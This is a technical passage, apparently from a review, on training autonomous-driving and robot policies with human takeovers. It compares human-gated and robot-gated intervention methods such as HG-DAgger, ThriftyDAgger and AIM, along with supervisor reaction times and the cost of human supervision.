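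After half an hour's practice, ten licensed drivers guided training with Hug-DRL and two simpler methods. One gave a fixed weight to imitating the driver, and the other used takeovers only to improve its predictions of reward. Each training session had 500 attempts, and the drivers could guide 30 in every 100. Their monitors were off for the rest. The average reward during training was −0.65 for Hug-DRL, −0.95 for the fixed-weight method, −0.81 for the method that only improved reward predictions, and −1.14 for reinforcement learning without human help.

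The same ten people then supervised Hug-DRL continuously, with the monitors on for every attempt:

| | Intermittent | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts open to guidance | 30 in 100 | all |
| Steps driven by hand | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| Average reward in unguided attempts | −0.42 | −0.26 |
| Workload, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) | 1.90 | 3.70 |

With intermittent guidance, people drove 40 percent fewer steps by hand, 70 percent fewer attempts were open to guidance, and the workload rating nearly halved. Measuring only the takeover rate would have understated the reduction in human effort.

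Wu and colleagues conclude that intermittent guidance trains the policy about as well as continuous guidance, because the difference in reward was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). This is weak evidence that the two are equal, because an experiment with only ten people could easily have missed a real advantage for continuous guidance. The participants also had another half hour of practice before the continuous sessions, which may have helped them. Intermittent guidance also lets the supervisor look away for 70 of every 100 attempts, which is possible only in a simulator.

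The evidence on driving experience has a similar weakness. Ten new participants, five with a driving licence and five without, guided the policy with no practice on the simulator. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between licensed and unlicensed participants. Practised participants achieved an average reward of −0.21 and unpractised ones −0.48, a difference they also report as not significant (p = 0.11). They infer that the method doesn't require skilled supervisors. But the gap of 0.27 is larger than the standard deviation within either group (0.14 and 0.17), so half an hour's practice may well be worthwhile.

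Fifteen more people helped to improve a policy that could already do the task. They guided it for ten attempts and then let it drive 20 alone. The rewards earned with a person helping did not predict how much each policy would retain. During the guided attempts, the three human-guided methods earned almost the same reward, between 1.02 and 1.06. When driving alone, Hug-DRL earned 0.92, the fixed-weight method 0.76, and the method that only improved its predictions 0.19.

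Wu and colleagues tested the trained policies in five road situations not used in training. Hug-DRL completed every drive. DAgger and the unaided reinforcement learner both completed 84.6 percent, the prediction-only method 76.9 percent and the fixed-weight method 65.3 percent. Two human-guided methods therefore did worse than the learner that had no guidance, despite earning more reward in training. The researchers suggest that poor human actions disrupted the training data. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 26 drives, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the results show that human time doesn't guarantee a better policy.

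Although 40 people took part, no single comparison of supervisors involved more than about 20 of them.

### How quickly people take over

A supervisor needs time to notice a mistake and act on it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers that the car requests. They measure the delay from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the mean delay per manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Across 520 cases in the research literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, with means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds. A minority of drivers take much longer than the rest, which the averages don't show.

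A training supervisor often gets no takeover request, or gets one too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two cars that drifted out of their lanes. One issued its request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. So the supervisor has to watch the road and the car instead of waiting for an alert.

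*Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* comes closer to this task because it measures delay from the first visible sign of a hazard. Mean delays ranged from 0.44 to 2.07 seconds, depending on the scene, the display and the participants' sex, but each group had only six people. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* cautions that the novelty of a simulator may keep participants alert, so laboratory results may underestimate the delay.

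The best recent evidence from real roads comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using driver-assistance systems. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of those cases, time-to-collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. This delay is not a reaction time, since most drivers who braked or steered had begun before then. Even when a takeover starts in time, the danger can keep growing for another second or so.

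Delay also damages the training data. At ten steps a second, a supervisor who reacts two seconds late leaves 20 steps of bad driving marked as acceptable in the log. Li, Peng and Zhou point out that the policy may already be correcting itself when the supervisor takes over, so the software can attribute the mistake to the wrong action.

Long stretches of watching probably make all this worse. Liang and colleagues list prolonged passive monitoring as a cause of fatigue. An experiment in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) used 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving to create conditions for fatigue. A HACO session involves more watching than that, although takeovers break it up. These studies don't track how the delay of someone supervising a learning policy changes over a shift. A one-hour limit is therefore a sensible precaution rather than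 a measured threshold.

### Drawing up a budget

A team can estimate the human cost of a training run before it starts:

1. Choose the test that will end training. The policy should have to drive without takeovers, in the hardest conditions it will face.
2. Divide the planned number of training steps by the number of steps per second. This gives the supervisor's total time, including watching.
3. Run a short pilot. Log the minutes of driving by hand, the minutes of watching, the number of takeovers, and how long the car had been going wrong before each one.
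4. Set a maximum session length and a minimum rest period, and work out how many sessions one person can do in a day.
5. Add practice, setting up, test drives and the time of anyone else who must be in the car.
6. Multiply by the number of supervisors and repeated sessions. With one supervisor and one session, nobody can tell whether the method or the person produced the result.
7. Keep some hours back for harder conditions, because takeovers are likely to rise again.

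For example, suppose five people each supervise one HACO-length session with each of two methods. Ten sessions of 50 minutes take 500 minutes. Half an hour of practice per person adds 150 minutes, for a total of 10 hours 50 minutes, not counting setup and testing. At HACO's takeover rate, the participants would drive by hand for only about 2 hours 20 minutes of that. If the sessions took place in a real car with an engineer also on board, the engineer's time would bring the total to more than 19 hours.

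### When a falling takeover rate misleads

Takeovers may become rare because the policy has improved or because the route has become easier, so a low takeover rate alone doesn't show that training can stop. In the Tianjin experiment, takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps and then fell until about step 40,000. Around step 50,000, Li, Wang and colleagues introduced more pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and the takeover rate jumped. It fell again by step 60,000, and by step 80,000 the car could complete the route alone. If they had stopped at step 40,000, after a little over an hour, the falling rate would have looked like success. Repeating the same routes in similar traffic makes takeover rates comparable.

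Why drivers take over also matters. Wang and Zhou analysed only 6,206 of their 16,446 takeovers, excluding those where the driver was making a planned manoeuvre, such as a turn, or where the situation was unclear. A route with fewer turns could therefore have fewer takeovers even if the policy drove no better.

A tired supervisor can also lower the takeover rate by missing mistakes or reacting later. Suppose takeovers fall from 20 an hour to 10, while the typical time-to-collision at takeover falls from four seconds to two. The supervisor is now letting dangerous situations develop further, so the lower rate isn't evidence that the policy is driving better. In a simulator, the team can test alertness directly by introducing faults at random times and measuring how long the supervisor takes to respond.

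After, say, 40 minutes without a serious mistake, even an alert supervisor can come to trust the policy too much and may intervene less. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that trust and readiness are separate, since someone may be willing to let the car drive but unable to take over. To check for misplaced trust, reviewers can mark the mistakes in recorded drives without knowing which session each came from. If takeovers have halved but the reviewers find as many mistakes as before, the supervisor has become more lenient and the policy still needs training.

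## Deciding when the human takes over

Supervisors spend most of a training session watching, so a car that could signal when it needed help might save most of their time. A *gate* is the rule for when control passes from the policy to the supervisor and back.

In human-gated training, the supervisor decides when to take over, and can miss a danger when tired or distracted. In robot-gated training, software computes a score at every step and requests a takeover when the score crosses a threshold. In a simulator, the person can look away between requests, but nobody corrects a danger that doesn't trigger a request.

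The two kinds of gate also produce different data. Human-gated takeovers collect corrections where a person saw a problem, while robot-gated ones collect them wherever the score is high. A poor score can fill the replay buffer with easy bends and leave out dangerous cut-ins. If nobody is watching, a step without a takeover shows only that the score stayed below the threshold, not that a person accepted the driving.

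### Predicting disagreement with the expert

An obvious time to call the supervisor is when they would do something different from the policy. But the software can't measure that difference without asking. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network, the safety policy, to predict it. Their method, SafeDAgger, works as follows:

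1. An expert drives, and the software trains a driving policy on the recorded actions.
2. The software compares the policy's steering with the expert's on recorded states. It labels a state unsafe if the squared difference exceeds 0.0025, and trains the safety policy to predict these labels.
3. The policy drives. When the safety policy predicts an unsafe state, the expert takes control.
4. The software adds only the flagged states to the training data, retrains both networks and returns to step 3.

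On a steering scale from −1 to 1, the threshold corresponds to a difference of 0.05. If the policy proposes 0 in front of the cones and the expert would steer −0.4, the difference is 0.4, far above the threshold.

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a car-racing simulator with roads altered to resemble highways. Over three rounds, it added 70,000 flagged states to the training data. Ordinary DAgger added the same number, chosen at random from up to 390,000 states per round. SafeDAgger improved much faster, and after the third round its policy drove the test tracks without a fault. The expert was a program that knew the exact positions of the other cars, so the experiment shows that flagged states make good training data, but not that a person could take over in time. A version that predicted disagreement one second ahead gave similar results, but one second is shorter than the average takeover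 delay of 2.72 seconds that Liang and colleagues found in the literature.

Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of danger. A steering difference of 0.05 may be harmless on a wide, empty road but enough to hit a cone in a narrow lane. Zhang and Cho's measure doesn't include braking, so a policy that steers straight at a stopped car without slowing down could count as safe.

### Disagreement among copies of the policy

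*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses an ensemble, several copies of the policy trained on the same task, to detect situations unlike the training data. The copies tend to agree in familiar situations, where the data constrain them, and to disagree elsewhere. The variance of their actions, which Menda and colleagues call doubt, therefore indicates how unfamiliar a situation is.

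Suppose the car approaches the cones at a familiar distance, and five copies of the policy output steering values of −0.42, −0.41, −0.40, −0.39 and −0.38. The variance is 0.0002. In an unfamiliar position, they output −0.4, −0.2, 0, +0.1 and +0.3, and the variance is about 0.058, nearly 300 times as high.

EnsembleDAgger lets the policy act only if it passes two tests:

- (average action of the copies − expert's action)² ≤ τ
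- variance of the copies' actions ≤ χ

Designers choose fixed values for the thresholds τ and χ. *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out that the expert has to supply an action at every step. The full rule therefore makes exploration safer, but the expert still has to be there throughout. Only the variance test can run without the expert, and later robot-gated comparisons use it that way.

Menda and colleagues tested the two rules separately on a simulated pendulum. The variance rule let the policy act near states it had trained on. The disagreement rule also let it act in scattered, often dangerous states where its action happened to match the expert's. On a simulated running robot, the variance rule produced a better policy for the same loss of performance during training. Neither experiment involved driving.

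The method assumes that experts keep their distance from danger, so unfamiliar states are more dangerous. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where even an expert has to pass close to a hazard. For example, a narrow gap between a cone and a lorry can be familiar from training, yet a small steering error there could still cause a collision.

### Adding risk and a request budget

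*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) deals with bottlenecks by adding an estimate of risk. Novelty is again the variance among copies of the policy. Another network learns Q, the discounted probability that the policy will complete the task from its current state, and risk is 1 − Q. The software requests help if either novelty or risk is too high.

The supervisor sets a budget, and the software computes the thresholds from it. With a budget of 1 percent, the software sets the novelty threshold so that 1 percent of all states the policy has visited score above it. It sets the risk threshold the same way.

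Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Novelty triggered requests on 1.15 percent of steps, and risk triggered them on 0.79 percent. The budget limits how often requests occur but not how long takeovers last, and the person controlled about 42 percent of the steps in successful training attempts.

Long takeovers can still be worthwhile if switching is expensive. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

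B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the number of steps lost in switching control both ways, and I is the number of steps the person controls per takeover. SafeDAgger averaged 3.89 takeovers and 19.8 human steps per successful attempt, and ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 and 43.6. Their burdens are therefore 3.89L + 19.8 and 0.88L + 43.6. ThriftyDAgger is cheaper once a switch costs more than about eight steps.

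It also trained a better policy. The robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for the human-gated HG-DAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test reduced the successes to 49.

In a further study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory game between the robots' requests for help, and the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots, and the average was 5.1 tasks. This is good evidence for robot gating when one person supervises several robots, but weaker evidence for it when one person supervises one car.

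The risk score is harder to use on a long drive because the discounted probability of reaching the goal falls with distance, even if the driving is perfect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that is certain to arrive in 500 steps has Q = 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so its risk score is 0.993. Designers would need nearer goals, such as clearing the next junction.

### Why a fixed uncertainty threshold fails both ways

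In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) compared the variance among policy copies with a person's takeover decisions in MetaDrive. While the policy was inexperienced, a vehicle ahead turned suddenly and the person judged a takeover necessary, but the variance stayed below the threshold. Later, a proficient policy approached a curve that the person trusted it to handle, but the variance rose above the threshold.

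Changing the threshold can't fix both errors. Suppose the sudden turn has a variance of 0.0008 and the harmless curve 0.0015. A threshold of 0.001 misses the turn and flags the curve. Lowering it to 0.0007 catches the turn but still flags the curve, and raising it to 0.002 stops flagging the curve but still misses the turn. The score is higher for the harmless curve than for the dangerous turn, so even a threshold that adapts over time needs a better score.

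*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, 2025) gives another example, in which a car is heading the wrong way but the policy's uncertainty is low. Uncertainty can fall after a few visits to a dangerous place, even if the policy hasn't learned to drive there safely. The paper also shows that copying people's takeover decisions can produce too many requests for help, because cautious supervisors sometimes intervene near a hazard when the car is driving correctly.

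### A score that follows the policy

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) from Cai and colleagues learns a warning score that is higher when a person would be more likely to intervene. The score is a *proxy value function*, meaning it is learned from human takeovers instead of a programmed reward.

The supervisor watches the first one or two drives and corrects the policy in the usual way. For each state s in which the person acted, training then pushes the score Q toward two targets:

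- Q(s, aₕ) moves toward −1, where aₕ is the person's action.
- Q(s, aₚ) moves toward +1 if the policy's action aₚ differs from aₕ by more than a threshold.

AIM measures the difference as a squared distance and compares it with a threshold ε. For one state, the training loss is

(Q(s, aₕ) + 1)² + f × (Q(s, aₚ) − 1)²

where f is 1 if the squared distance exceeds ε and 0 otherwise. At the cones, suppose the person steers −0.4, the policy proposes 0 and ε is 0.02. The squared difference is 0.16, so f = 1. If the person's action currently scores −0.5 and the policy's scores 0.2, the loss is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89. Training reduces it by lowering the score of −0.4 and raising the score of 0.

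These labels cover only states in which a person acted. AIM spreads them to other states by temporal-difference learning, which moves the score at each step toward 0.99 times the highest score of any action at the next step. A highest score of 1 gives a target of 0.99 one step earlier and about 0.90 ten steps earlier. The score can therefore rise before the car reaches the place where a person had to intervene. When Cai and colleagues removed temporal-difference learning, success in MetaDrive fell from 82 to 57 percent.

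AIM requests help when the policy's proposed action scores above β. The software keeps resetting β to the 95th percentile of the scores that the current policy's actions receive in stored states from its own driving.

Requests should become rarer as the policy improves. Once it proposes −0.35 at the cones, the squared difference from the person's action of −0.4 is only 0.0025. The label of +1 no longer applies, and the low target for −0.4 tends to pull down the scores of similar actions. Cai and colleagues attribute the decline in requests to these falling scores, but that can't be the whole explanation, because β is a percentile and falls with them. The stored states also include difficult ones from earlier, weaker driving, so an improved policy may encounter fewer states that rank in the top 5 percent. Takeovers also end sooner when the policy's actions are closer to the person's.

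On a simple test road, after 2,000 training steps, AIM requested help only near the cones and a roadblock. By 3,000 steps it had stopped requesting help at the roadblock, and by 4,000 it made no requests. ThriftyDAgger was still requesting help at both obstacles.

### How much AIM improved on earlier gates

In the main MetaDrive experiment, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Every step counted for human-gated methods because the expert had to watch throughout, while only steps with the expert in control counted for robot-gated methods. PVP is a human-gated method that learns a proxy value function from takeovers.

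| Method | Gate | Expert-controlled steps | Total steps | Expert's share | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | human | 900 | 2,000 | 45% | 61% |
| PVP | human | 400 | 2,000 | 19% | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | robot | 2,000 | 3,600 | 55% | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | robot | 2,000 | 9,500 | 21% | 58% |
| AIM | robot | 1,900 | 7,700 | 24% | 82% |

Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40 percent in takeover cost and learning efficiency. The table supports that figure for success, since AIM's rate of 82 percent is about 1.4 times ThriftyDAgger's 58 percent, with nearly the same number of expert-controlled steps. It doesn't show a 40 percent cut in takeovers, and the expert's share of control was slightly higher with AIM. In a separate grid-navigation task, AIM needed 400 expert steps against ThriftyDAgger's 2,000 and had a higher success rate.

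All these experiments used trained neural networks in place of people. The MetaDrive expert had been trained for 20 million steps and could respond to a request immediately. A person who had looked away would need time to understand the scene, and the car could crash before they responded. Cai and colleagues list the lack of human trials as a limitation and assume that the expert always acts correctly.

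The comparison also favours robot gating if somebody has to watch the car the whole time. AIM's 7,700 steps take nearly 13 minutes at ten steps a second, while the human-gated methods had only 3 minutes 20 seconds. A person could skip most of AIM's time in a simulator that pauses at each request, but a supervisor in a real car would have to watch all of it, so a fair test there would give the human-gated methods the same 13 minutes.

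### Handing control back

A robot-gated system also needs a rule for returning control to the policy, and using the same threshold in both directions can cause rapid switching. Suppose the system requests help when risk rises above 0.6 and returns control when it falls below 0.6. If risk goes 0.61, 0.59, 0.62, 0.58, control switches at every step. ThriftyDAgger avoids this with a stricter limit for returning control. If that limit were 0.3, the person would keep driving until risk fell below it.

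ThriftyDAgger returns control to the policy when two conditions are met. The risk must fall below the median for states the policy has visited, and the squared difference between the policy's proposed action and the person's must be no greater than its average on states where the person has acted. AIM uses only the comparison of actions. The policy keeps proposing actions while the person drives, and it regains control when the squared difference falls to ε or below. Cai and colleagues set ε to the average squared difference on the stored human data.

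Agreement at a single step can be a coincidence. Halfway past a row of cones, both the person and a poor policy may steer straight ahead, even if the policy would steer back into the cones a moment later. In a real car, it would be safer to require a second or two of continuous agreement as well as low risk, and to let the supervisor refuse the handover.

### When the supervisor makes mistakes

All these gates assume that the person drives well after taking over. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, relax this assumption with PE-RLHF, a human-gated method that combines takeovers with standard traffic models. When the person takes over, the software also computes an action from two models. One controls speed and following distance:

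acceleration = α × (1 − (v/v₀)^η − (s*/s)²)

Here α is the maximum acceleration, v is the car's speed, v₀ is its desired speed, and η controls how sharply acceleration falls as v approaches v₀. The gap to the vehicle ahead is s, and the desired gap is s*. If s is half of s*, the last term is 4 and the car brakes hard. In the other model, the car changes lanes when its gain in acceleration, adjusted for the effect on following drivers, is large enough.

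An ensemble of networks then estimates the long-term value of both actions. The car executes the person's action if its estimated value is higher by at least a set margin, and otherwise executes the traffic models' action. Huang and colleagues compared PE-RLHF with HACO, which always executes the person's action. Their practised supervisors had at least 20 hours' experience in MetaDrive, and their novices had less than one hour.

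| Supervisor | Method | Takeover rate | Safety violations in training | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | HACO | 31% | 37 | 82% |
| Practised | PE-RLHF | 26% | 17 | 85% |
| Novice | HACO | 48% | 166 | 75% |
| Novice | PE-RLHF | 29% | 35 | 83% |

The fallback helped novices most. Late in training, the software rejected almost all of their actions. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the novices were tired or inconsistent.

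In theory, the combined controller does at least as well as the traffic models alone. But that guarantee depends on accurate value estimates, and it sets a low minimum because the traffic models alone completed only 31 percent of test drives. They often got stuck behind cones, roadblocks and broken-down vehicles, where a person's correction is most useful. In a real car, software that wrongly rejected a person's emergency steering would also remove the last safeguard.

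Xue and colleagues' agent-gated shared autonomy handles poor supervision differently. When its gate requests a takeover, the person drives for a fixed number of steps. The person also rates whether the request was justified and whether this takeover went better than the previous one. These ratings train the gate to estimate the long-term value of requesting help. The driving policy learns from a reward of −1 for its last action before each takeover and 0 for its other actions, and it never copies the person's actions.

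Students new to MetaDrive tested the method under random control delays and speed changes. They were involved in 7,900 of 20,000 steps, and the policy succeeded in 40 percent of test drives. PVP required attention on all 20,000 steps, and its policy succeeded in 17 percent. Participants rated the concentration required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for PVP.

This is better evidence about human effort than an experiment with neural experts, though a policy that fails 60 percent of its drives is far from ready for the road. The fixed length of takeovers is another obstacle, because a driver avoiding a collision can't hand back control after a fixed number of steps. In tests on simulated walking and running robots, takeovers of four steps worked better than takeovers of ten, but in a car that makes ten decisions a second, four steps last only 0.4 seconds.

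### Choosing a gate

The choice depends mainly on whether the car can wait for an answer.

| Training situation | Suitable gate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real car in traffic | Human-gated, with software alerts as an extra | Supervisor's attention |
| Simulator that can pause | Robot-gated, after a few human-gated drives | Dangers the score misses |
| Several simulated cars, one supervisor | Robot-gated, with a request budget | Requests that arrive together |
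| Inexperienced supervisors in a simulator | Either, with a check on the quality of their actions | Errors in that check |

Before relying on a robot gate, a team can test it on recorded drives. A reviewer who can't see the gate's scores marks every moment when they would have taken over. Suppose the reviewer marks 50 moments and the gate requests help in time for 45 of them, but makes 150 requests in all. The gate has missed 10 percent of the necessary takeovers, and 70 percent of its requests were unnecessary. The team should repeat the test after large updates.

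Robot gating also has a more basic problem, which is that the system can't request help with an error it doesn't detect. Suppose the camera network can't distinguish a fallen grey cone from the road surface. Every copy of the policy may then output the same action, driving straight ahead, and the variance between them will be close to zero. SafeDAgger's safety policy takes its input from the driving policy's image-processing layers, so it may miss the cone too. AIM learns when to request help from states in which a person has acted, so its score may also stay low. Fully learned intervention agents have the same problem.

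A separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, can catch some of these errors. It might detect the cone and trigger a request regardless of the policy's score. Random checks can find others. If one in every 1,000 steps without a request contains an undetected error, a random sample of 1,000 such steps has a 63 percent chance of including at least one error. A sample of 3,000 raises the chance to 95 percent. But reviewers check these samples after the drive, so on a public road somebody still has to watch for mistakes that trigger no request.

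## Training a policy to copy corrections

A two-second takeover leaves about 20 recorded steps in which a person drove the car out of trouble. The simplest way to use them is to add them to the training data and train the policy to reproduce them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, built a training loop on this idea:

1. A person drives, and the software trains a first policy on the recording.
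2. The policy drives while the person watches. When the car gets into a situation the person considers unsafe, they take over, drive back to safety and return control.
3. The software adds the steps the person drove to the training data and discards the steps the policy drove.
4. The software retrains the policy on the whole collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

During a takeover, the person has sole control of the car and can feel how it responds, so their actions should be better examples than DAgger's labels.

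Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles about 30 metres apart. The policy received seven numbers, such as the car's speed and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. It started from 10,000 human-driven steps, and each of five further rounds added about 2,000. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain imitation. The team then repeated the training on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. In roughly a kilometre of test driving per method, plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger had no collisions and stayed on the road. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving for statistical significance.

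EnsembleDAgger needs a threshold for how much the copies of a policy may disagree, but has no method for choosing it. Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set this threshold, by recording the disagreement at the start of each one and averaging the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from positions where the disagreement was above the threshold as when it started from positions where it was below.

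### When routine driving outvotes a correction

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a policy retrained without the steps it drove itself can change its behaviour a great deal and make new mistakes. Keeping those steps holds the policy close to its current behaviour, but they can outnumber the corrections so heavily that the corrections have little effect on training.

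Suppose a session has 10,000 steps and the person drove 500 of them. A random training batch of 200 steps then contains about 10 corrections. Suppose also that the network can't distinguish between the recorded approaches to a row of cones. In 19 out of 20 of these steps the policy drove straight, with steering of 0, and in the other the person steered −0.4. Minimising squared error trains the network to output the average, −0.02, which is too little steering to avoid the cones.

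Mandlekar and colleagues' method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), gives each correction the weight

α = (steps the policy drove) / (steps the person drove)

Here α is 9,500 / 500 = 19. In practice, the software draws half of every batch from each group, so a batch of 200 now has 100 corrections. At the cones, the weighted average becomes (19 × 0 + 19 × (−0.4)) / 38 = −0.2. This is ten times the previous steering but half of the person's, because IWR also copies the policy's steering from just before the takeover. The weighting also gives any bad corrections 19 times the weight.

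Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on a simulated robot arm, which people corrected remotely by moving a smartphone. The arm threaded a rod through a ring in one task and loaded a coffee machine in the other. After the first policy, every method received about the same amount of additional human control.

| Method | Threading, success | Coffee machine, success |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
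| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps kept, no reweighting | 74.7% | – |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The difference came mainly from how the software used the data. When the researchers applied IWR to the threading data collected with HG-DAgger, the success rate rose from 75.3 to 87.3 percent. But only one person supervised the threading task, and three supervised the coffee machine task. The percentages are also for the best saved version of each policy, which inflates the results for all the methods.

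It is unclear how much of this gain carries over to driving. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that lane keeping tolerates imprecise steering, while a robot arm needs an exact sequence of movements to get through a narrow opening. Driving through a narrow gap between a cone and a lorry is more like the arm's task. *BlenDAgger* (2026) lists other extensions of HG-DAgger, including different ways of sampling the training data and a separate network that learns to adjust the policy's output.

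### Learning from the absence of a takeover

IWR treats all of the policy's own driving as worth copying, even the mistake that made the person take over. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the method that Spencer and colleagues proposed in 2020, separates the mistake from the acceptable driving that came before it. It learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, where a higher cost means worse driving, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest cost. Each recorded step sets a constraint on Q:

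- While the person lets the policy drive, its actions are good enough, so Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- Just before a takeover, its actions are bad, so Q(s, a) > B.
- During a takeover, the person's action is better than any alternative a′, so Q(s, aₕ) < Q(s, a′).

B is the border between acceptable and unacceptable driving. Its exact value doesn't matter, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. Training penalises each broken constraint by the amount by which Q misses it:

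- good enough: max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- bad: max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- takeover: the sum of max(0, Q(s, aₕ) − Q(s, a′)) over the alternatives

A step on a clear road should have a cost of at most 0, so a cost of −0.3 incurs no penalty. A step just before a takeover should have a cost of at least 0, so a cost of −0.2 incurs a penalty of 0.2. During the takeover, the person's action should have no higher a cost than the alternatives. If the person's steering has a cost of 0.1 and the only alternative, driving straight on, has a cost of −0.3, the penalty is the difference, 0.4. Training reduces this penalty by lowering the cost of the person's action and raising the cost of the alternative. With these formulas alone, a cost of exactly 0 for everything would also incur no penalty, so an implementation should require a small margin.

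Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. It started with very bad settings and one example drive, and a person supervised it around a sharp right turn. The researchers marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The car learned to make the turn consistently without a collision after 311 steps, or about a minute, of human control.

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with even less help, using 223 human steps out of 560, compared with EIL's 311 out of 1,120. But its final policy weaved, and its steering was about 60 percent jerkier than EIL's. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, while EIL had also learned from the smooth driving that the person didn't interrupt. Plain imitation never learned to avoid collisions, even with 1,680 steps of demonstrations. The test involved one person supervising one turn, so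 it is weak evidence of how the methods compare on a full-size car.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to use the steps where the human didn't take over. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy can imitate recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that need them. For example, a car might learn to swerve expertly at the last cone but never learn to change lanes early.

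The amount of intervention matters too. In simulation, EIL learned less from an expert who took over at the slightest flaw, because the policy rarely got far enough into trouble to learn from it. EIL did no better with an expert who almost never took over, because the policy received hardly any corrections.

### When corrections are late or poor

EIL depends on correctly identifying which steps were bad. At ten steps a second, a 15-step window covers only 1.5 seconds, so it misses the start of a mistake that a distracted supervisor takes three seconds to correct. A longer window would include the start of the mistake but would mark good driving as bad whenever the supervisor reacted quickly.

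Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, find that a policy learns less from late takeovers than from prompt ones. A supervisor who takes over just before the car hits a tree shows the policy how to miss the tree but not how to stay on the road, so more takeovers are needed until one comes early enough to show that. In their trials, supervisors sometimes reacted too slowly to prevent a crash, and sometimes waited to see whether the policy would correct itself.

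Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, extends EIL by asking supervisors roughly how tolerant they were before each takeover. The software then compares pairs of short driving segments. Suppose segment A ended in a takeover and segment B did not, and the supervisor was at least as tolerant during A as during B. A must then contain more bad driving. The software trains a cost for each action so that the probability of A being worse,

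P = e^(cost of A) / (e^(cost of A) + e^(cost of B)),

is close to 1. If the total costs are 2 for A and 1 for B, P is 0.73, and training widens the gap. Comparing many pairs helps to show which actions inside a long window actually led to takeovers. The policy then learns to choose low-cost actions everywhere and to copy the person where the person drove. In simulated highway, roundabout and junction driving, this produced fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay.

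Corrections made promptly can also be poor examples. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people correcting simulated robot arms in 24 training runs. The corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations of the same kind of work, and the finished policies often selected different, better actions in the same states. For instance, a person might grasp an object from the left while the policy was learning to grasp it from the right, and copying the person would train the policy toward a mixture of two incompatible grasps. *Q-OIL* therefore uses corrections mainly to suggest what a reinforcement learner should try.

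They also found that people stepped in when the arm had stopped making progress, not after any single bad action. This may not apply to cars, because a driver who sees a collision coming can't wait for progress to stall. The poor quality of the corrections is more likely to carry over, since drivers also have to improvise under time pressure.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that methods such as EIL work well only with consistent interventions, which average drivers can't be expected to provide. Ren and colleagues also warn that directly imitating drivers' takeovers in production cars may reinforce late reactions.

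### Applying one correction to the next few steps

If a policy is about to drive into the cones, it will probably make the same mistake a tenth of a second later, and again after that. With HG-DAgger, the person may have to correct each of these steps separately. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, the same team that developed AIM, spread each correction over several predicted steps. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

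1. Once a second, the policy proposes an action aₚ, and the software predicts the car's path if it repeats aₚ for the next ten steps.
2. The screen shows the supervisor this path, in red if it leads to a collision and in green if it is safe.
3. The supervisor either lets the policy drive for the next second or takes over.
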